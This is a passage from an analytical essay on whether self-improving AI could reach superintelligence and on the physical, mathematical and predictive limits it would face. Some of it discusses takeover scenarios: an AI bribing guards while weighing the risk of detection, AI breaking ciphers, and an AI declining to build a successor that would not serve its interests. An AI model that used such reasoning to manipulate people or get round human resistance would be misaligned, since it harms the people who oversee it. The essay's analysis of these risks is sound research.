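Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, also treat the acceleration of progress and the distance to effective physical limits as separate questions. They describe three feedback loops that could drive an explosion and call the one in AI software the classic case. The software loop could reach its limit while slower loops, such as chip production, continued.

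### Would a fixed supply of chips choke the loop?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, AI systems doing this research might spend most of their time waiting for results, even if they think a thousand times faster than people.

The model can include this with one more number, a, which measures how strongly better software speeds up research. Doubling the software's efficiency multiplies the pace of research by 2^a, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before. The original model sets a = 1. Progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1, so at r = 1.5, a would have to be above two-thirds. If a were one-half, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last, and the first ten would take nearly 18 years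 instead of the original model's 4.4.

Optimists about the self-improvement loop can reply that efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. A better researcher also wastes fewer experiments. Yudkowsky's scenario similarly assumes that an AI could make large gains by using its existing computing power better, or by renting or stealing more at short notice. He adds that extra hardware would increase the returns on better algorithms.

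The reply works only if small experiments are informative about large models. If researchers have to test every important idea on the largest model they can train, better software lets them build a larger model but not run many more tests. Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, have predicted performance very well over limited ranges, though simple versions sometimes fail. This supports the optimists for modest extrapolations, but a loop that ran for forty doublings would go far beyond any range anyone has checked.

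All this applies to AI research, where experiments run on computers. Developing drugs and machines also requires physical tests, which add a separate delay.

### Implausible growth, or growth that stops early

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not overcome the case for scepticism. In Chalmers's example, this growth requires dozens of generations in a row, each 10% more intelligent than the last.

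The model already accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. At r = 1.5, each doubling needs 59% more research than the one before, but the loop still accelerates because the research workforce has become twice as productive. A sceptic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The estimates of r neither establish this nor rule it out.

Thorstad's objection is stronger against sustained growth. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising as the quantity grows, is a strong assumption. In finite natural systems, friction usually slows such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes extreme. Nobody knows at what point growth in AI research would start to level off. An r above 1 for ten doublings is a much weaker assumption than an r above 1 all the way to the physical limits,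 and the resulting thousandfold gain in efficiency might be enough to cause trouble.

Yudkowsky's fizzle shows how self-improvement could stall well short of the physical limits. Suppose that the return on thinking grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests a million units of work in itself gets back about 13.8 units. If it adds those to the original million and invests the total, the return changes only in the fifth decimal place, so the loop has converged. Such a system might also find that every individual change to its design makes it worse, even though a very different design would be far better.

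Chalmers doubts that this last trap would hold for long. There are so many ways to vary a mind that some route to improvement will probably remain open, and a designer who sees a promising but very different design can adopt it directly, even if the designs in between are worse. He concludes that such methods could take AI far beyond ordinary human abilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that self-improvement would reach the limits of physics.

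Chalmers himself thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle to an explosion. People might decide to prevent it, or an AI+ might decline to build a successor, perhaps because its designers made it reluctant or because it saw that a more intelligent successor would not serve its interests. Yudkowsky sets this possibility aside and asks how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to. That makes sense for studying returns, but his answer can't be read directly as a forecast because it assumes the AI is trying to improve.

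### Newport's objection

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) dismisses the argument more bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. He thinks that such a machine, if possible, is many key innovations away, and that enlarging language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, will not be nearly enough. He sees the labs' talk of models that program better versions of themselves as a way to avoid those technical details, and as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

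The age of Good's argument is no evidence against it. The argument depends on machines that can program, and no machine could write a useful computer program in 1965, but some can now. Still, Newport is right that "the AI will work it out" is not a technical plan. It depends on AI systems finding the missing innovations, and how well they do research is the point in dispute.

He also notes that some of the most impressive AI systems, including those behind Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins, have little to do with language models. In 2013 Yudkowsky treated predicting the structure of proteins as a milestone that a self-improving AI might pass on its way to building molecular machines. Specialised programs passed it without redesigning themselves or building such machines. Yudkowsky could answer that he had in mind a general AI, which could work out how to use the result. Still, one ability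 improved rapidly while others did not, which Chalmers listed as an obstacle.

### AI research done by AI

AI already contributes to its own development, although Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun. They think AI systems are plausibly producing better training data for their successors. They also cite AI that has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation of neural networks, and has improved the circuits of production chips. A self-improvement loop would need such gains, but each gain would also have to bring the next one sooner, and these examples don't show that.

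Automating part of the work also speeds up research less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher's job consisted of equally long tasks, and AI agents did half of them instantly. The researcher would finish only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Even if agents did 90% of the tasks, the job would go only ten times as fast. The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, so it doesn't describe a laboratory where people still do a substantial share.

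The International AI Safety Report found that progress on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, has accelerated. Genewein and colleagues cite this as a sign that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly. But spending on chips was growing quickly over the same period, so AI improving itself may explain little of the acceleration. The acceleration also doesn't measure r.

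A steady trend would be hard to interpret too. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more research to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying much of that extra research without the trend bending upwards. Once AI was doing most of the work, however, an accelerating loop would make progress speed up. A better test would keep the stock of chips fixed, hand the research over to AI agents, and see whether the second doubling in efficiency took less time than the first.

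## Ceilings set by physics and mathematics

Even a self-improvement loop that never stalled would eventually reach a limit. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, and mathematics limits what any amount of computing can achieve. Whether there is much room for improvement above human ability depends on how high these limits are and whether they are real limits.

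### The physical limits on computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. When a computer resets a memory cell from an unknown value to zero, two possible states become one, and the lost uncertainty has to reappear as heat in the surroundings. The least possible heat per erased bit is

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A machine in deep space at 3 kelvin could erase bits for a hundredth of that. The cost applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid nearly all erasure by keeping its intermediate results and later running the calculation backwards to clear them. This takes extra memory and time.

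Bremermann's limit is a cap on how fast matter can process information. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², and quantum mechanics limits how often a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. From these two facts, Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second.

The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981, limits how much information a memory of a given size and mass can store. A sphere of mass M kilograms and radius R metres can hold at most 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R bits, or about 2.6 × 10^42 bits for something the size and weight of a human brain. Storing more in the same space would require more mass, and enough mass would collapse into a black hole.

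Seth Lloyd combined such limits in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). He imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that turned all its mass into energy for computing. It would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. (The speed is four times Bremermann's because Lloyd used a sharper form of the quantum limit.) No known material could hold its contents, which would be at hundreds of millions of degrees. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, so matching the laptop's speed would take nearly 120 doublings.

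The speed of light would affect how a superintelligence was organised more than any other limit. Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the far side of the earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. To a mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, the wait would feel like 22 minutes. At the million-fold speed in Vinge's prisoner example, it would feel like a day and a half. Copies of such a mind on different continents would work more like colleagues who write to each other than parts of one brain.

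### How far the brain is from these limits

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At room temperature, Landauer's principle limits a machine with that much power to erasing about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. His main range was 10^13 to 10^17.

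Those two numbers count different things, because one arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If each operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would be enough for 7 × 10^18 operations a second. That is 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate and 70 times the top of his range. Unless his estimates for the brain are far too low, physics allows far more thinking per watt than people manage.

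*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues from hardware speed that machine intelligence has a lot of room above the human level. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If a machine needed a thousand sequential switches to do the work of one firing, then at a billion switches a second it could do the work of a million firings a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. This figure leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many steps that takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps, because biological computation is mostly parallel.

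The argument is sound but incomplete, because speed requires more than fast switches. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, one H100 has enough raw computing power to run one brain at normal speed. Running it 10,000 times faster would take 10,000 of them, drawing about 7 megawatts. They would also have to be close together. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires every 10 milliseconds. At 10,000 times the speed, that interval shrinks to one microsecond, in which light travels only 300 metres. This creates a trade-off between a mind's size and its speed. If all its parts had to exchange signals at every step, the mind would have to fit inside a large building. At a million times normal speed, it would have to fit within three metres and, with chips like these, get rid of 700 megawatts of heat.

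More computing power doesn't always improve performance at a task. A machine with 7,000 times the brain's computing power would still only draw at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes. More computing also can't recover information that nobody measured, which limits forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather.

### Energy, heat and chips

Practical limits constrain computers long before Landauer's or Lloyd's limits do. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, about 240,000 times the Landauer minimum if each operation erases a thousand bits. Much of that energy goes into moving numbers between memory and processor. Most of the heat comes off about eight square centimetres of silicon, so the chip gives off several times as much heat per unit of area as a kitchen hotplate.

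Electricity is also a limit. Genewein and colleagues mention investment in AI data centres that draw a gigawatt, which could power about 1.4 million H100s if none of it went on cooling. They say spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of 2.5 each year. If power use grew at that rate from one gigawatt, it would exceed the average output of all the world's present power stations within nine years. That growth would require building more power stations and the chips to use their electricity.

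Waste heat would eventually limit computing on Earth even if power were free. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Fusion-powered machines that released heat equal to 1% of that sunlight, about sixty times humanity's present use, would warm the planet by a degree or two. An AI that wanted to preserve the climate would have to stop around there or move its computers into space, but an AI that didn't mind the warming could go further.

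These limits affect how soon a superintelligence could become very powerful, but they are a poor reason to expect it to stay near the human level. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a gigawatt of 2022 chips already has the raw computing power of more than a million brains, but the chips lack software that uses that power as well as a brain does.

### What the limits rule out

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence: fundamental physics, the pace of events in the real world, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, the complexity of problems, and logic. They concede that these limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a complete human brain, is possible.

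The speed of light rules out getting a reply from the nearest star in less than eight years, whoever sends the message. A treatment for ageing, however, would presumably rearrange a modest number of molecules using little energy, nowhere near the Landauer or Bekenstein limits. Whether such a treatment is possible depends on how cells work. Genewein and colleagues point out that some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be realised with finite space and energy. Nobody knows whether a cure for ageing is among them.

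Effective omnipotence covers only physically possible outcomes, so these limits don't count against it. The limits that matter for human resistance are those that prevent an AI from undoing something people have done, and the best candidates come from mathematics.

### Questions that no program can settle

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H predicts that it would, D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. H therefore cannot exist, and a superintelligence that runs on a computer cannot correctly determine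 for every program and input whether the program will stop.

Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit on proof in 1931. If a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a program and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from it. A mathematician or a superintelligence can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but other true statements will remain unprovable from the larger set.

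Neither theorem gives humans much protection. Both rule out a method that works in every case, and people have no such method either. Programmers often prove that particular programs stop, usually by writing them so that the proof is easy.

The theorems matter more for self-improvement. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends Turing's result to practically every question about what programs compute. An AI therefore could not have a general test for whether a proposed successor would pursue the same goals. But it could restrict itself to successors it could prove things about, passing over some better designs for the sake of safety.

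### Hard to find, easy to check

Many problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but trying every group is hopeless. With three billion users, there are more than 10^2,200 groups of 300, and Lloyd's ultimate laptop would have performed only about 10^68 operations if it had been running since the Big Bang.

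That calculation rules out blind search, but a cleverer method might exist. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check that quickly. The most famous open question in computer science is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A fast algorithm for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including the general version of the Facebook one, would give a fast algorithm for them all.

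Nearly all experts expect that P does not equal NP, but this would mean only that every algorithm for the hardest problems in NP is slow on some inputs. The inputs that people care about might still be easy. Programs called SAT solvers routinely settle logical formulas with very large numbers of variables, although the general problem is as hard as any in NP. Conversely, Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

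Settling for a good answer instead of the best one also helps. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch discusses finding the shortest tour of a list of cities when a direct trip is never longer than a detour. A fast algorithm known since 1976 always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. A delivery company seldom needs the perfect route, and neither would an AI moving an army. In discussing superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods frequently do well with far less computing.

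This weakens complexity theory as a defence against a superintelligence. To rely on it, people would have to ensure that the AI faced a hard case where an approximate answer was useless. Ciphers are designed to present such cases, but few other obstacles are.

### Three supposed ceilings that fell in 2026

For many problems, nobody could prove that the best known algorithm was the best possible, so computer scientists assumed it was and drew conclusions from that. In October 2026, AI refuted three of the most widely known of these assumptions.

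One assumption concerned 3SUM, the problem of whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research had improved on it only very slightly. Another assumption concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, which had taken about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

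Both improvements come from a faster way to multiply two long, thin grids of numbers when only some entries of the product matter. The algorithm follows a method from 1982 but skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude's algorithm used an identity from 1981 that happened to have the right structure.

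In practice the gains are tiny. For a billion numbers, the saving on 3SUM is a factor of

n² ÷ n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 ≈ 1.017,

or less than 2%, even if each step of the new method took no longer than a step of the old one. To halve the work, the list would need about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

The third assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows in proportion to

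n × log log n ÷ √(log n),

which is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of n. But "eventually" is a long way off. With a billion variables and logarithms to base 2, the new factor is still about 0.9. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows as 1.618^n, or about 2^(0.69n). If the unknown constant in the new exponent were 1, the new algorithm would overtake the old one only for formulas with more than 10^25 variables.

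Fortnow adds that the result offers no new help in finding the shortest tour, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. He expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat current SAT solvers.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about why he believed all three assumptions. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find better algorithms, though he acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence. He now suggests weaker assumptions, such as that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" something slightly better.

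These refutations are a reason to be wary of arguing that a superintelligence could not do something because generations of experts have failed to do it. But they give little support to the view that a capable enough mind could overcome every limit. The three assumptions were precise claims about exponents, so a tiny improvement was enough to refute them. The practical limits on 3SUM and shortest paths have hardly changed.

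### A ceiling that AI proved

Matrix multiplication, by contrast, saw decades of slow progress and then a large improvement in 2026. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ steps, an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969, and by 1990 others had reached 2.376. Gasarch's history shows how little it fell after that. The record was 2.3713 in 2024, and an AI system from Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.3712 in August 2026. In October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25.

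Many researchers expected the answer to be 2, since the product has n² entries and any method has to write them all down. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that it is 2.25 for arithmetic circuits, which can add, subtract, multiply and divide the entries but cannot look at their individual digits. According to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), another of Gasarch's posts, such a circuit needs at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications in the obvious method. There is no such proof for Boolean circuits, which work on the bits themselves, so they may still allow a faster method.

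The computer scientist Scott Aaronson never expected this to be much easier than proving that P does not equal NP. His *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) also describes a matching result for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. The standard method since the 1960s takes about N log N steps. OpenAI found one that takes roughly N√(log N) and proved that no circuit of the relevant type can do substantially better.

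| Problem | Steps before | Steps after | Saving at a size of one billion, ignoring constants | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.6% | n, to read the numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 1.0% | n², to write the answers |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.3712 | n^2.25 | 12-fold | n^2.25, for arithmetic circuits |
| Fourier transform | n log n | about n√(log n) | 5.5-fold | about n√(log n), for linear circuits |

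For matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, AI reached the limit and then proved that it was the limit. No later AI, however intelligent, will find an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication with a lower exponent. For 3SUM and shortest paths, the best known methods take far more steps than the proved minimum, and faster methods may or may not exist.

Even a proved ceiling covers only the kind of machine and the exact task in the proof. Before 2026, researchers had proved that a restricted type of algorithm needs about n² steps for 3SUM. That proof is still correct, but Claude's algorithm isn't of the restricted type. Similarly, to speed up its own neural network, an AI could use approximate matrix products or compute only the entries it needed. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) thinks the new bound will not change practical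 computing at all, because it concerns how the number of operations grows as matrices get ever larger.

Some proven minimums on the number of operations a problem requires are too weak to matter at ordinary sizes. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic analogue of the claim that P does not equal NP. It concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers like the determinant in school algebra, but without the minus signs. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. For 1,000 rows, ignoring an unknown constant, the proof's formula gives a minimum of about half a million operations, fewer than the million numbers in the grid. The best known method needs about 2^1,000 operations.

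### Fortnow's Optiland

When a foundation offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems in 2000, Fortnow and his colleagues joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million, because a fast way of finding proofs would solve the other six. In 2026 AI found proofs for some of those problems without any such algorithm. Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for a world that has nearly all the benefits of P = NP but where encryption still works, and he thinks AI is leading there. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that people are running out of real problems, other than breaking codes, that would need P = NP.

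His argument suggests that a superintelligence could far exceed human ability. If good methods can handle most of the hard problems that come up in practice, computational complexity will rarely stop it from getting what it wants. Still, the evidence so far is strongest in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer quickly. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI's October release settled 372 major open problems, but that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. Nobody knows how many of the rest are merely harder and how many no method can solve.

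Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he compares setting language models on the problem to asking a crowd of cavemen to reach the moon. Aaronson, by contrast, wrote after the results of November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Patrick, a reader of Fortnow's blog, raised a good objection to such a firm forecast. He argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow is in effect confident that people would have failed for centuries.

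This disagreement matters less to the question of power than one might expect. A proof that P does not equal NP would confirm a ceiling that nearly everyone already assumes, and it would not show whether typical cases are hard. A practical algorithm showing that P equals NP would be a much greater shock. Fortnow would welcome it because it could help cure diseases, though it would also break most of the ciphers in use. Gasarch doubts that civilisation would come through the period of broken ciphers in good shape.

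### Ciphers with and without a proof

Most encryption on the internet depends on problems that seem hard. The RSA cipher, for example, relies on the apparent difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Computers can multiply the primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to reverse the process, or proved that no such way exists.

Ciphers based on hard problems can be secure only if P does not equal NP, but even a proof of that would not make them secure, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Every call*. A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in nearly every other, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for almost any key its users pick. The cipher also needs a shortcut that works only for the intended reader.

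Aaronson thinks it would be astonishing luck if the new AI mathematicians found no weakness in any current cipher. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had already found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which are ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. But those standards also rest on unproved assumptions. Days earlier, Otto (2026) had reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Claude models had separately found a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the standards.

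The security of the one-time pad doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. The sender and receiver share a secret key of random letters, as long as the message. To encrypt, the sender moves each letter of the message forward through the alphabet by the amount the matching key letter gives (0 for A, 1 for B and so on), going back to A after Z. With the key JNK, the message YES becomes HRC. To decrypt, the receiver moves each letter back by the same amount.

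An eavesdropper who sees HRC learns only that the message has three letters. The key JNK turns it back into YES, the key URE turns it into NAY, and every other three-letter combination has its own key. All 17,576 possible keys are equally likely, so HRC gives the eavesdropper no further evidence about which message was sent. Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that this secrecy is perfect. A superintelligence that tried every key on Lloyd's ultimate laptop would only get a list of every possible three-letter message.

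The proof assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. If someone encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted text from the other, which removes the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. American and British codebreakers could read parts of thousands of Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued some pages of its pads twice.

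The pad doesn't prevent tampering either. An attacker who correctly guessed that HRC meant YES could work out the key and replace the message with an encrypted NAY. Users can protect against this by using more secret random numbers to calculate a check on each message.

Few people use one-time pads, mainly because the two sides must securely exchange keys in advance, and a key must be as long as all the messages it will encrypt. Cheap storage has made this much less of a burden for plain text. Two people who met once to share a one-terabyte drive of random data could send each other a thousand words a day for about 450,000 years. A superintelligence that couldn't break the cipher could still copy the drive or read the decrypted messages on the recipient's screen.

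## Ceilings on prediction

Much of the future can't be predicted from the available information, just as a message encrypted with a one-time pad can't be read without the key. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the exact position of everything in the universe. A superintelligence might know the forces just as well, but it would have to measure the positions, and every measurement has some error.

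A small initial error often hardly matters. If an astronomer's estimate of Jupiter's position is off by a kilometre today, the prediction for next year will be off by only a few kilometres. In other systems, small errors grow so quickly that forecasts soon become useless, even if the forecaster knows the laws perfectly.

### The forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that a measurement is off by d₀ and that errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, the forecast will be off by

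d₀ × e^(λt).

If the forecaster can tolerate an error of D, the forecast is useful until the error reaches D. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(D ÷ d₀).

The quantity 1/λ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Making a measurement a million times more accurate extends the prediction horizon by about 14 of these growth times, because ln(1,000,000) is about 14. A further millionfold improvement adds only another 14. The formula is approximate, since λ is an average and errors stop growing once they are as large as the system allows.

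*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple chaotic system, in which an object's position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. With a starting error of one ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom, the forecast lasted 49 seconds. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely extended the forecast to 74 seconds.

How far ahead a machine can predict depends on how fast errors grow, so the paper's conclusion that superintelligent machines might be barely better than people at predicting and planning is too broad. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but forecast errors grow over a timescale of about five million years, so astronomers can forecast the orbits far beyond any date that matters to a planner. Even a slightly longer horizon can be very valuable. The paper concedes that a machine able to predict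 the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, works through a more physical example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between the disks are 5 centimetres wide.

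Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Tilting a surface by some angle turns a rebounding ball by twice that angle, so the paths now diverge by at least 2d/R. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least

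L × 2d/R = 5d

apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could say whether the ball would hit the next one.

A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. A superintelligence that placed it a million times more precisely could predict fewer than nine additional bounces.

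Heisenberg's uncertainty principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones, so Heninger overstates it in arguing that it rules out anything better than atomic precision. For an 80-gram steel ball, it would allow a precision of about 10^−17 metres. But even that would add only ten bounces to the forecast, and the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably ruin the forecast sooner.

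### From pinball to people

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that a task can have little room for improvement either because people already do it almost perfectly or because it is too hard for any mind to do well. They argue that forecasting a chaotic system is often the second kind of task. Rounding errors, heat and outside disturbances all add to the initial uncertainty, and some of these sources can't be removed. Past the prediction horizon, extra intelligence can't improve the forecast or any plan that depends on it.

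The statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact path is not. A casino makes money from roulette because it knows the odds, even though it can't predict where the next ball will land. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but in some systems the odds change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to the brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

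Manipulation may not require predicting how each person will respond, but knowing the odds is enough only if failed attempts carry little risk. Suppose that one guard in a hundred would take a bribe and an AI couldn't tell which. If it approached a thousand guards, it would almost certainly find one who agreed. However, about 990 would refuse, and any of them could raise the alarm.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

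Weather is the best test of the argument, because forecasters check their predictions every day. Heninger and Johnson write that for forecasts more than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations are less accurate than a guess based on historical averages for the same place.

The idea that weather forecasts can't reach beyond about two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, according to Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). Charney's group found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. People usually credit the idea to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In 1969, he argued that errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms, and that the small-scale errors spread to the larger features.

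Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors in the largest features take seven days to ruin a forecast. Errors in features half that size take 3.5 days to spread to the largest ones, errors in features half as big again take 1.75 days to spread up one size, and so on. The total is

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days,

however small the first error was. This ceiling is stricter than the horizon formula, under which a better measurement always buys a little more time.

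Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecasts with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make each forecast more accurate. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days.

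Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim describe the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could identify them in advance. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so nobody could have identified them from the observations available then.

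The altered starting conditions may not have been more accurate. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment seems to have compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes this more likely. Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and fitted a small correction to GraphCast's internal parameters for each date. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from changing the starting conditions. A good fit after the fact therefore can't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. They write that they are less certain their earlier result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because of possible overfitting,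 in which a model matches the quirks of one stretch of weather.

The two-week limit is therefore in doubt, at least for weather patterns hundreds of kilometres across, but errors still grow exponentially. In GraphCast, small differences double about once a day, so forecasting ten days further ahead requires starting data about a thousand times more accurate. Forecasting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would require a starting error about 10^110 times smaller than the error the forecaster could tolerate. A superintelligence with excellent sensors might be able to forecast the weather a month ahead, but not a year ahead.

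### Forecasting human affairs

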